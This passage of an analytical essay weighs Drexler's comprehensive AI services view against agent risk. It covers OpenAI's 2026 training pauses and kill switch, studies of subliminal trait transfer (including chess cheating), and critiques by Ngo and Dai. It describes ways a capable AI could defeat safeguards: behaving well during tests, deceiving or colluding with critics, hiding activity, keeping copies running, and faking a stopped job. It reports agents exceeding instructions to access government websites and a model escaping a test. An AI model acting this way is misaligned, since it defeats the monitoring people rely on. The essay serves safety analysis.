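| When | What OpenAI stopped | What it wanted before restarting |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the Hugging Face incident | Research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or reach the internet | A more secure way to run code, and a check of each workload |
| For two weeks, before 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Stronger barriers and wider monitoring |
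| Still on hold on 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller runs and more evidence that the model behaves as intended |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Confidence in additional safeguards |

These pauses are good evidence that people at OpenAI could still interrupt the loop. The company says that the new security rules brought "great cost and delays", but a two-week pause adds only about 8 per cent to a six-month round of development. The pauses are weaker evidence that OpenAI can prevent incidents, since it began the first one after a model had got out. They also don't show what would happen if a model tried hard to keep its training going.

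OpenAI has since built a central switch, described in *Control Room*, that connects to every research job in which a model produces output and stops that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. That output includes the attempts models make during reinforcement learning, so the learning soon stops too, because the training program has nothing new to score. The output also stops if Control Room itself breaks down. This protects against an attacker who disables the system, but not necessarily against one who makes a running job look as if it has stopped.

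People may take much longer to decide to use the switch than the switch takes to work. Under the targets OpenAI set in August, up to an hour could pass between the first sign of trouble and an order to stop. If a thousand copies of a model each write 100 words a second, they produce 3.5 million words in 35 seconds and 360 million in an hour. Speeding up the decision would therefore help far more than speeding up the switch. In November OpenAI said it now trains its most capable models without internet access, and that a job stops automatically, without anyone having to decide, if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

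Chip and electricity suppliers could also slow the loop, but only while supplies are short. In one of Burtsev's simulations, the world has eight times the computing power that human-level AI needs by the time it arrives, and computing power never limits progress. In another, the world has only three quarters of what is needed, and the shortage delays even human-level AI. Computing power was scarce at OpenAI in September 2026. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription to preserve capacity for existing ones.

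### Dangers without a dangerous agent

OpenAI's alarm about Astra came from testing that one model. OpenAI counts a model's cyber abilities as critical if, among other things, the model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. Testing one model is a sensible way to look for that ability. But Astra had no part in the Hugging Face incident, and tests of a single model can fail to detect that many systems together are speeding up AI development.

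Burtsev simulates this with three rival blocs of countries or companies. Each is below his threshold for self-amplification, a ratio of 1, but improvements that spread between them raise the combined ratio to about 1.15. In the simulation, human-level AI arrives after 9 years and superintelligence about four and a half years later. If AI gives no help with research, human-level AI takes 24 years and superintelligence another 72. The blocs also put in a fifth more effort, but that alone would bring human-level AI forward only to year 20. In this illustrative case, inspectors who examined each bloc separately would find that none had passed the threshold.

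An alarm triggered only by a very capable system may also come too late. In another of Burtsev's simulations, the ratio rises slightly above 1 and falls below it again well before AI reaches human level. That short period of amplification helps bring human-level AI forward from year 24 to about year 13. The amplification would be hard to notice at the time. If the ratio is 1.05, research gets harder at a rate of 30 per cent a year, and improvements take six months to feed back, his formula implies that the effect of an improvement grows by only about 1.3 per cent a year.

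The improvements can also reach people outside any laboratory's control. In April 2026 OpenAI predicted that a few leading American laboratories wouldn't keep the most advanced cyber abilities to themselves for long, because techniques spread and competitors adapt. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, and they can't recall the copies, monitor them or shut them down centrally. If open-weight models match a laboratory's best system after six months, everyone else has about six months to prepare for a danger the laboratory discovers in that system today.

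This also limits what one company can achieve by pausing, because a laboratory with a six-month lead loses that lead if it stops for six months while others continue. At a staff meeting in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the idea of OpenAI and rival laboratories voluntarily pausing together, though Siddiqui notes that they may find it hard to agree. OpenAI also said that month that it would advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when to slow or stop development.

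People can do harm with improved AI even if every system does exactly what its user asks. Drexler warns that AI services could help people who intend harm, and that a service useful to one person may threaten another's job, privacy or security. He also worries about services that hurt people who welcome them, such as more addictive games or messages designed to appeal whether or not they are true. Companies competing for customers may even prefer to offer manipulative advice if customers find it more appealing than honest advice.

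Drexler thinks that an economy full of AI services would also show some of the tendencies that Omohundro expects in a single agent. People keep useful software and discard the rest, so the services that survive are good at attracting money and computing power. Competition then leads people to fund better AI. He compares this to an ecosystem, in which species compete for resources although the ecosystem has no will of its own. Shutting down one service would leave these pressures in place.

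### Whether a capable agent could remove the safeguards

Someone who holds the agent view can accept that these safeguards exist but argue that they won't last. A capable enough agent could behave well during tests, so that developers learned nothing from the gap between versions. It could act faster than its monitors, deceive its critics or persuade them to help, and get computing power elsewhere, as in Yudkowsky's scenario of an AI that breaks into other people's computers. On this view, the safeguards work only below some level of ability, and a fast loop of self-improvement would soon take the agent past it.

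Some events in 2026 support this reply. Beaumont reports that before the September pause, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. OpenAI also expects AI models to drive most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. The gatekeepers will then increasingly be AI systems, and people may be able to read their weights no better than those of the models they guard. Drexler grants that fast progress with private tools could leave one group far ahead of the rest, which would make it harder for outsiders to check that group's systems.

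Drexler argues that an agent's power depends on what everyone else can do. He uses Bostrom's term "superpower" for an ability, such as hacking, in which one agent substantially exceeds the rest of civilisation combined. An agent that could break into any computer today would have no hacking superpower if defenders had already used equally capable AI to find and fix the weaknesses. Drexler expects defenders to have that opportunity because he expects powerful AI services to exist before powerful self-modifying agents.

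He gives a similar answer to a worst case in which superintelligent systems cooperate without communicating, having worked out that others like them exist. He argues that systems clever enough to do this would also work out that they faced critics and competitors with opposing tasks, and that deception was risky.

Drexler's answer works only if people prepare in time. Access to capable AI doesn't secure a computer until somebody uses it for that purpose, and the agent may need only one weakness that the defenders missed. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether the checks can improve as fast as the systems they check, and laboratories could gather evidence on that:

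| Safeguard | Result that would support Drexler | Result that would support the agent view |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps between versions | Testers keep finding faults that colleagues have deliberately planted, even in more capable models | More planted faults get through with each generation |
| Monitoring and halting | Surprise halts stop a model that has instructions to keep working | The model hides its activity or keeps a copy running elsewhere |
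| Independent critics | Critics expose bad proposals even when they would gain by keeping quiet | Critics with different training learn to cover for the proposers |
| Control of inputs | Agents with instructions to get extra computing power fail to obtain it | Agents obtain it and keep it after people try to take it back |

Laboratories would have to run these tests in a secure environment and repeat them for each generation, giving the testers the newest tools. A single clear failure would show that a safeguard doesn't work against models of that ability. If the safeguard holds, that is weaker evidence, because a more capable model might still defeat it, and a model that could already defeat it might choose not to during a test. The trend would be more informative than any one result. If the share of planted faults that testers miss rises from 2 to 4 to 8 per cent over three generations,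 the checks are falling behind, and at that rate testers would miss nearly a third of them two generations later.

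## What the picture of an improving technology leaves out about safety

Laboratories have chances to check AI systems because development happens in separate stages and different systems do different jobs. Drexler's account is reassuring largely because of these separations. He describes a process in which a finished product doesn't take on the aims of the system that built it, independent systems look for its faults, research stays inside the laboratory, and each component does a limited job.

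Drexler usually claims less than this. He writes that a product need not inherit everything its builder contains, and that research need not affect the outside world directly. Both statements could be true even if no laboratory worked that way. The safety of the process therefore depends on how far these separations hold in practice, and on what it would take to enforce them.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

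If an AI system builds a translation program, we have no obvious reason to expect the program to share the system's aims. Drexler even lists distillation, in which developers train one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher), as one way to limit what an AI system contains. A small student can't hold all the information stored in its teacher.

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an effect called subliminal learning, which makes distillation look less clean. Their basic experiment goes like this:

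1. The researchers give a teacher model a trait, for instance by instructing it to love owls.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers, such as 845, 778, 982.
3. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. They train a student on the remaining numbers. The student starts as a copy of the same model, without the instruction about owls.
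5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

According to Nature Asia, students mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for students whose teacher had no favourite. Students also picked up the trait when the teacher wrote computer code instead of numbers. Scientific American reports that in a second part of the study, the teachers were misaligned models that gave malicious-seeming answers. Students that had seen only these teachers' numbers became more likely to give unethical answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

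Cloud and colleagues attribute the effect to the models' shared starting point. The same weights produce a model's numbers and its opinions about animals, so training the student to produce numbers more like the teacher's also changes its other answers. If both models began with the same weights, this training tends to make the student more like the teacher in general.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested traits closer to what people worry about than a fondness for owls, which is harmless and easy to detect. In one experiment, a teacher model played chess against a program it could beat only by cheating, for example by overwriting the record of the board. The researchers adjusted the teacher's internal activity until it tried to cheat in every game, and then trained students on number sequences it generated. In another, they trained a teacher to answer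 in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name.

| Teacher | Student after training | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to cheat in every chess game | Tried to cheat in 58.3% of games | 10.9% for the model before training |
| Answered in French if the prompt contained a woman's name | Did so for 23.5% of such prompts | 0.0% for prompts with a man's name |
| Counted letters correctly 95.2% of the time | Counted correctly 59.8% of the time | 27.3% for the model before training |

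The French-speaking student was trained only on numbers. A developer who tested it only on prompts without women's names would have found nothing wrong. The letter-counting student was trained on the teacher's answers to ordinary requests, after the researchers had removed anything about counting or spelling. So a product can also gain an ability that its developer believed was absent from the training data.

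These students learned behaviour, but nobody has shown a student inheriting a long-term plan. Dubiński and colleagues chose their traits as stand-ins for scheming and secret loyalties, which are hard to produce and measure reliably. In the chess and French experiments, the students also learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next piece of text, which contain more information than the text alone.

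### When the transfer fails

Subliminal learning is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trace it to LoRA, a common training method that uses relatively little compute because it freezes the original weights and learns a limited set of adjustments to them. The effect was strongest when this set was medium-sized, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the wording around the question. One student model trained from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers when the test began with the same standard instruction as its training, but in 12.9 per cent without that instruction, close to the untrained model's 8.9 per cent.

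Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, also found that transfer was typically absent when they trained all the weights without constraints. Transfer became stronger when they added a penalty that discourages the model from changing much, even though a careful developer might add such a penalty to keep stray traits out. Adding more data also made transfer stronger.

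Some traits don't transfer at all. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that instructing the teacher produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models, and that it failed for a more complex bias, the belief that AI is superior to humans. Transfer between unrelated models is also rare. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a preference for cats, dogs or tigers did not transfer in either direction between OLMo and Qwen, two separately developed models. Qwen students of an OLMo teacher that preferred tigers chose tigers 2.6 per cent of the time, down from 8.4 per cent before training.

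Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found exceptions to both limits. In small models, a preference could pass between different designs, and also when they trained all the weights. The effect was much weaker between different designs. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 per cent of students showed the preference more strongly than any student in the comparison group, with a median increase among them of 35 percentage points. Across two different designs, 14 per cent of students did so, with a median increase of 2.5 points.

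Tang and colleagues also tested a method that developers increasingly use to refine their models, in which the student writes the text and the teacher only supplies probabilities for each next piece of it. Preferences passed to the student more consistently this way, and with less training, even though the student never saw any text the teacher had written. The researchers also found that they could not tell from a teacher's bias alone how much it would pass on. When they moved the statements of preference from the end of the teacher's training documents to the beginning, the teacher was about as biased as before but passed on much less.

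In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, the students always showed a trait less strongly than their teachers, so a trait might fade over several generations. If each student kept 60 per cent of its teacher's tendency, about 8 per cent of the original tendency would remain after five generations. But cheating might not fade, because it can raise a model's score on a badly designed test, and reinforcement learning would then strengthen the tendency again in every generation.

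These experiments refute the idea that a developer can keep a builder's traits out of a product just by removing every mention of them from the data, but not Drexler's more modest claim that a product need not inherit them. On present evidence, the most dependable way to prevent inheritance is to train the product from a model unrelated to the builder. A company whose best starting point is its own latest model would give up a lot by doing this. Because subliminal learning transfers traits partially and unpredictably, it is not much use to an agent that wants to pass on its goal intact, but it is also hard for developers to rule out.

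### One model as builder, tester and critic

Any critic, however clever and independent, would approve the owl-preferring teacher's numbers, because they contain nothing objectionable. Comparing them with an unaltered model's numbers might help a little. In one family of small models, Tang and colleagues generated sequences that matched the teacher's only in how often each number appeared, and these still passed on 40 to 92 per cent of the preference. A critic could therefore have noticed the unusual frequencies, but not their connection to an animal.

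Most faults leave clearer traces, and to catch them Drexler relies on a variety of systems to propose, test and criticise each design. His precautions are mainly meant to prevent collusion. For example, the systems keep no memory of earlier problems and get little information about one another. But copies of one model can all miss the same fault without colluding.

Suppose a laboratory uses the same model family to prepare training data, test the resulting model and review both jobs. The builder, which has to keep test questions out of the training data, removes exact copies but misses reworded ones. The tester also checks for exact copies and finds none. The critic reviews both jobs and finds them sound. The new model then scores well partly because it has already seen reworded versions of the questions. Drexler's precautions against collusion would not have prevented this, because none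 of the three systems lied or colluded.

A laboratory can measure how independent its checkers are. If it plants 100 faults and the tester and the critic each find 80, independent checkers should miss about four of the same faults. If they miss 18 of the same faults, the critic has found only two of the 20 that got past the tester, so it adds very little. The result also depends on the source of the planted faults. A model from the same family will tend to leave out the kinds it can't generate, which are the ones the laboratory most needs to know about.

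Even checkers that could find a fault may not look for it. People in a group sometimes do less because others could also act, a tendency called diffusion of responsibility. AI agents that work as a team might do the same, each leaving the checking to the others.

This could cancel the benefit of extra checkers. If an agent working alone has a 90 per cent chance of checking a risky step, and each of four agents in a team has a 40 per cent chance, at least one of the four will check it about 87 per cent of the time. The team does more checking in total but is slightly more likely to leave the step unchecked. If all four tend to skip the same steps, that likelihood is higher still.

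A laboratory could guard against this by making one agent responsible for each check. Drexler's design partly does this, because its critics have the specific job of finding a proposer's mistakes. The risk is greater for anyone who expects many AI services to check one another without assigning them specific checks.

A laboratory therefore can't assume that the builder and checker are independent when copies of one model do both jobs, and has to engineer that independence. Assigning responsibility takes almost no effort, but avoiding shared blind spots is much harder because it may require a separately trained model.

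### Research that reaches the outside world

Drexler argues that basic research can move fast without putting the world at risk. This assumes that the results stay in the laboratory until somebody builds an application, which is true of some research. For example, researchers can improve a program that labels photographs by training it on one set of stored pictures and scoring it on another, and nobody outside the laboratory will notice.

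Research on agents is different because part of an agent's ability is acting on things. To find out whether an agent can book a flight or repair online software, researchers have to let it act somewhere, and the real internet is the most convenient place. Drexler's builder uses the scores from such tests to revise its designs, so the tests are part of the improvement loop.

In the Hugging Face incident, which led to the first of OpenAI's pauses in 2026, an unreleased model got into outside systems during an internal test.

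Faster research makes unintended effects on people outside the laboratory more frequent, even if the models get no worse. Suppose one test in 200,000 has such an effect. A laboratory that runs 100,000 tests a month will cause one every two months on average. If AI helps it run ten million tests a month, it will cause about 50 a month, and staff will have to investigate them while the next round of research is under way.

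Laboratories can restore much of the separation by testing agents on disconnected copies of websites. But a copy is never quite complete, and an agent that recognises it as a copy may behave differently. Internal use is harder to isolate than testing. Employees who give a model ordinary work may need it to download software or send messages, so the company has to decide which outside systems the model may reach and what it may do there.

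Isolation also wouldn't stop the transfer that Cloud and colleagues describe. A research model with no internet access can write training data for a product that has it, and a tendency to cheat might pass to the product through that data.

The assumption that basic research has no direct effect on the world is already false for research on agents. It is still true of much work on algorithms, and laboratories can make it true of more research by containing the systems they study, provided the barriers can hold a system that looks for ways around restrictions.

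### Ngo's dilemma

Drexler's remaining source of reassurance is that each service does a bounded task with limited time and resources. He argues that developers who optimise a system for such a task will remove everything irrelevant to it, leaving the system "no spare time to daydream about world domination". This is persuasive for a translation system, but optimisation only removes what doesn't help with the *measured* task, so if cheating is the easiest way to get a high score, stronger optimisation will favour it.

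In *Comments on CAIS*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019) objects that more powerful services are harder to make safe individually, but weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single agent.

Ngo's case for the second half starts from tasks that don't divide neatly between services. To write his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it, and draw on a wide range of other knowledge. He doesn't see how one service could understand the ideas and another write the essay. He accepts that a powerful AI might have separate parts, but thinks parts the system has learned for itself will outcompete parts whose roles people can understand. He points out that if any useful piece of computation counted as a service, we could call each lobe of the human brain a service, and the combination would be as dangerous as ever.

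Handing work from one service to another can also cause failures. Suppose a task has ten stages, each done by a different service, and each service completes its stage and passes on everything the next one needs 98 per cent of the time. The whole task then succeeds about 82 per cent of the time. A single system that succeeds 90 per cent of the time will win customers even if nobody can see how it works.

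For weak services to do a wide range of jobs, something, which Ngo calls an overseer, has to decide which services to use and in what order. It would need a broad understanding of the world, skill at planning, and enough time to follow a complicated project to the end. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the overseer from bounded services too, which again raises the question of whether divided systems can compete.

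Ngo also expects companies to remove people from the process. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategy or on another AI's execution of it, the company has little reason to keep the executive. The company may then combine these systems and tell them to maximise shareholder value, a goal with no natural end. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

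The dilemma is strongest as an objection to the forecast that AI will remain divided into bounded services. General-purpose language models have since taken over many jobs that Drexler expected specialized systems to do, as Ngo's argument would suggest. The dilemma doesn't show that bounded services are impossible, and Ngo expected them to replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before a single superhuman system arrived. He thought Drexler had a good model of the early steps but a worse one of the later period, which worried Ngo most.

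### Dai's question

Drexler hopes that people will use powerful AI services to build strong defences before anyone builds a powerful self-modifying agent. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, asked why there would be time for this. Once the services existed, somebody could make an agent by connecting a service that makes plans to one that carries them out and giving the pair access to the internet. If that took a week, people would have only a week to build the defences.

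Drexler's report offers a partial answer. He describes the self-modifying agent as needing conceptual breakthroughs, while AI services can grow out of ordinary research, and he argues that putting every ability into one agent adds difficulty. Dai replied that most of these arguments show only that agents won't come before services, not that agents will come much later or that connecting existing services would be hard.

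Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had written a summary of the report, tried to defend the interval. He noted that training methods at the time produced systems that optimised over limited periods, so it was unclear how anyone would get one that planned far ahead. A planner that thinks for an hour and an executor that takes one step at a time are both bounded, and he suggested that together they would have no reason to seek power. Dai replied with the example of a request for a cure for cancer, where a planner that stopped after an hour could still produce a plan that involved deceiving or even killing people. Somebody who read the plan could reject it, but Dai imagined a builder in a hurry who had the planner write only for the executor, without trying to make the plan readable to people.

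Shah conceded the point but thought it still mattered that the dangerous step would now be in a written plan. A person or another AI might spot it there, whereas nobody could look for it inside a single opaque agent. He thought developers might keep such checks by default if they were easy enough, though that wouldn't stop the hurried builder Dai described. Shah agreed that the question was important and that Drexler's arguments weren't strong enough to convince everyone.

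In correspondence with Shah, Drexler argued that whatever joins abilities inside an agent could also join separate services. He added that most subjects have few direct links; organic chemistry, for example, has little use for ancient Greek. Shah thought a divided system would cope better with unfamiliar situations. But he expected a single integrated system to do better at any particular task, given enough data and computing power, leaving divided systems to handle only the newest and hardest tasks. He also expected services to become harder to interpret as developers integrated them more closely.

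Dai was right about how easily people could join the parts. With a modern scaffold, a model can write a plan, carry out each step with outside tools, and revise the plan when something fails. Such a system is not necessarily the self-modifying agent with endless goals that Drexler had in mind, and it doesn't prove that one will follow immediately. But nobody should count on the parts being hard enough to assemble to leave time for defence. People who want that time will have to start early or restrict what others may connect.

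### Drexler's warnings about coupled services

Drexler warns that AI services which influence one another could develop "emergent, unintended, and potentially risky agent-like behaviors", and he never claimed that a collection of safe parts must be safe. He is especially concerned about tightly coupled components in AI research. He therefore wants research on dangerous agents to continue, partly so that designers can recognise arrangements of services that might behave like a dangerous agent.

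Consider three programs that a laboratory might use to speed up its work:

- A builder proposes and trains new models.
- A scheduler gives more computing power to builders whose models pass more tests.
- A test manager drops any test that more than half of the models fail, on the assumption that the test is faulty.

Each of the laboratory's three programs has a limited job and can stay the same for years. Suppose some models learn to cheat. They pass more of the ordinary tests, so their builders get more computing power and produce more models like them. Eventually most models cheat and fail the tests designed to catch cheating, so the test manager drops those tests. From outside, the laboratory appears to be gathering resources and disabling its own oversight, as a hostile agent might, although none of the three programs has either aim.

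The laboratory could prevent this by requiring a person to approve the removal of any test. That would loosen the coupling without slowing the work much, since tests rarely need removing. Drexler expects developers to notice and avoid arrangements that cause trouble, and he argues that this is easier than confining a superintelligent agent that is working against them. He is probably right that it is easier, because the laboratory can replace one program without a struggle, but someone still has to notice the pattern before the tests are gone.

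Drexler also warns that people may deliberately build highly adaptive agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, and says these agents present "particularly difficult problems". He sees "no bright line between safe CAI services and unsafe AGI agents", where CAI stands for comprehensive AI and AGI for artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's. A developer can turn a safe service into an unsafe agent in small steps, by giving it a longer deadline, then a memory, then permission to call other services.

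Developers have to build components to be bounded and stable, then keep them that way despite commercial pressure to broaden them and connect them more closely. An inspector learns little about a system's safety from hearing it called a service, and an inspection may be out of date as soon as someone connects the system to another. A laboratory with 20 components can test each one separately, but they form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. It can't realistically test every combination, so it has to decide in advance which components may influence one another and block all other interactions.
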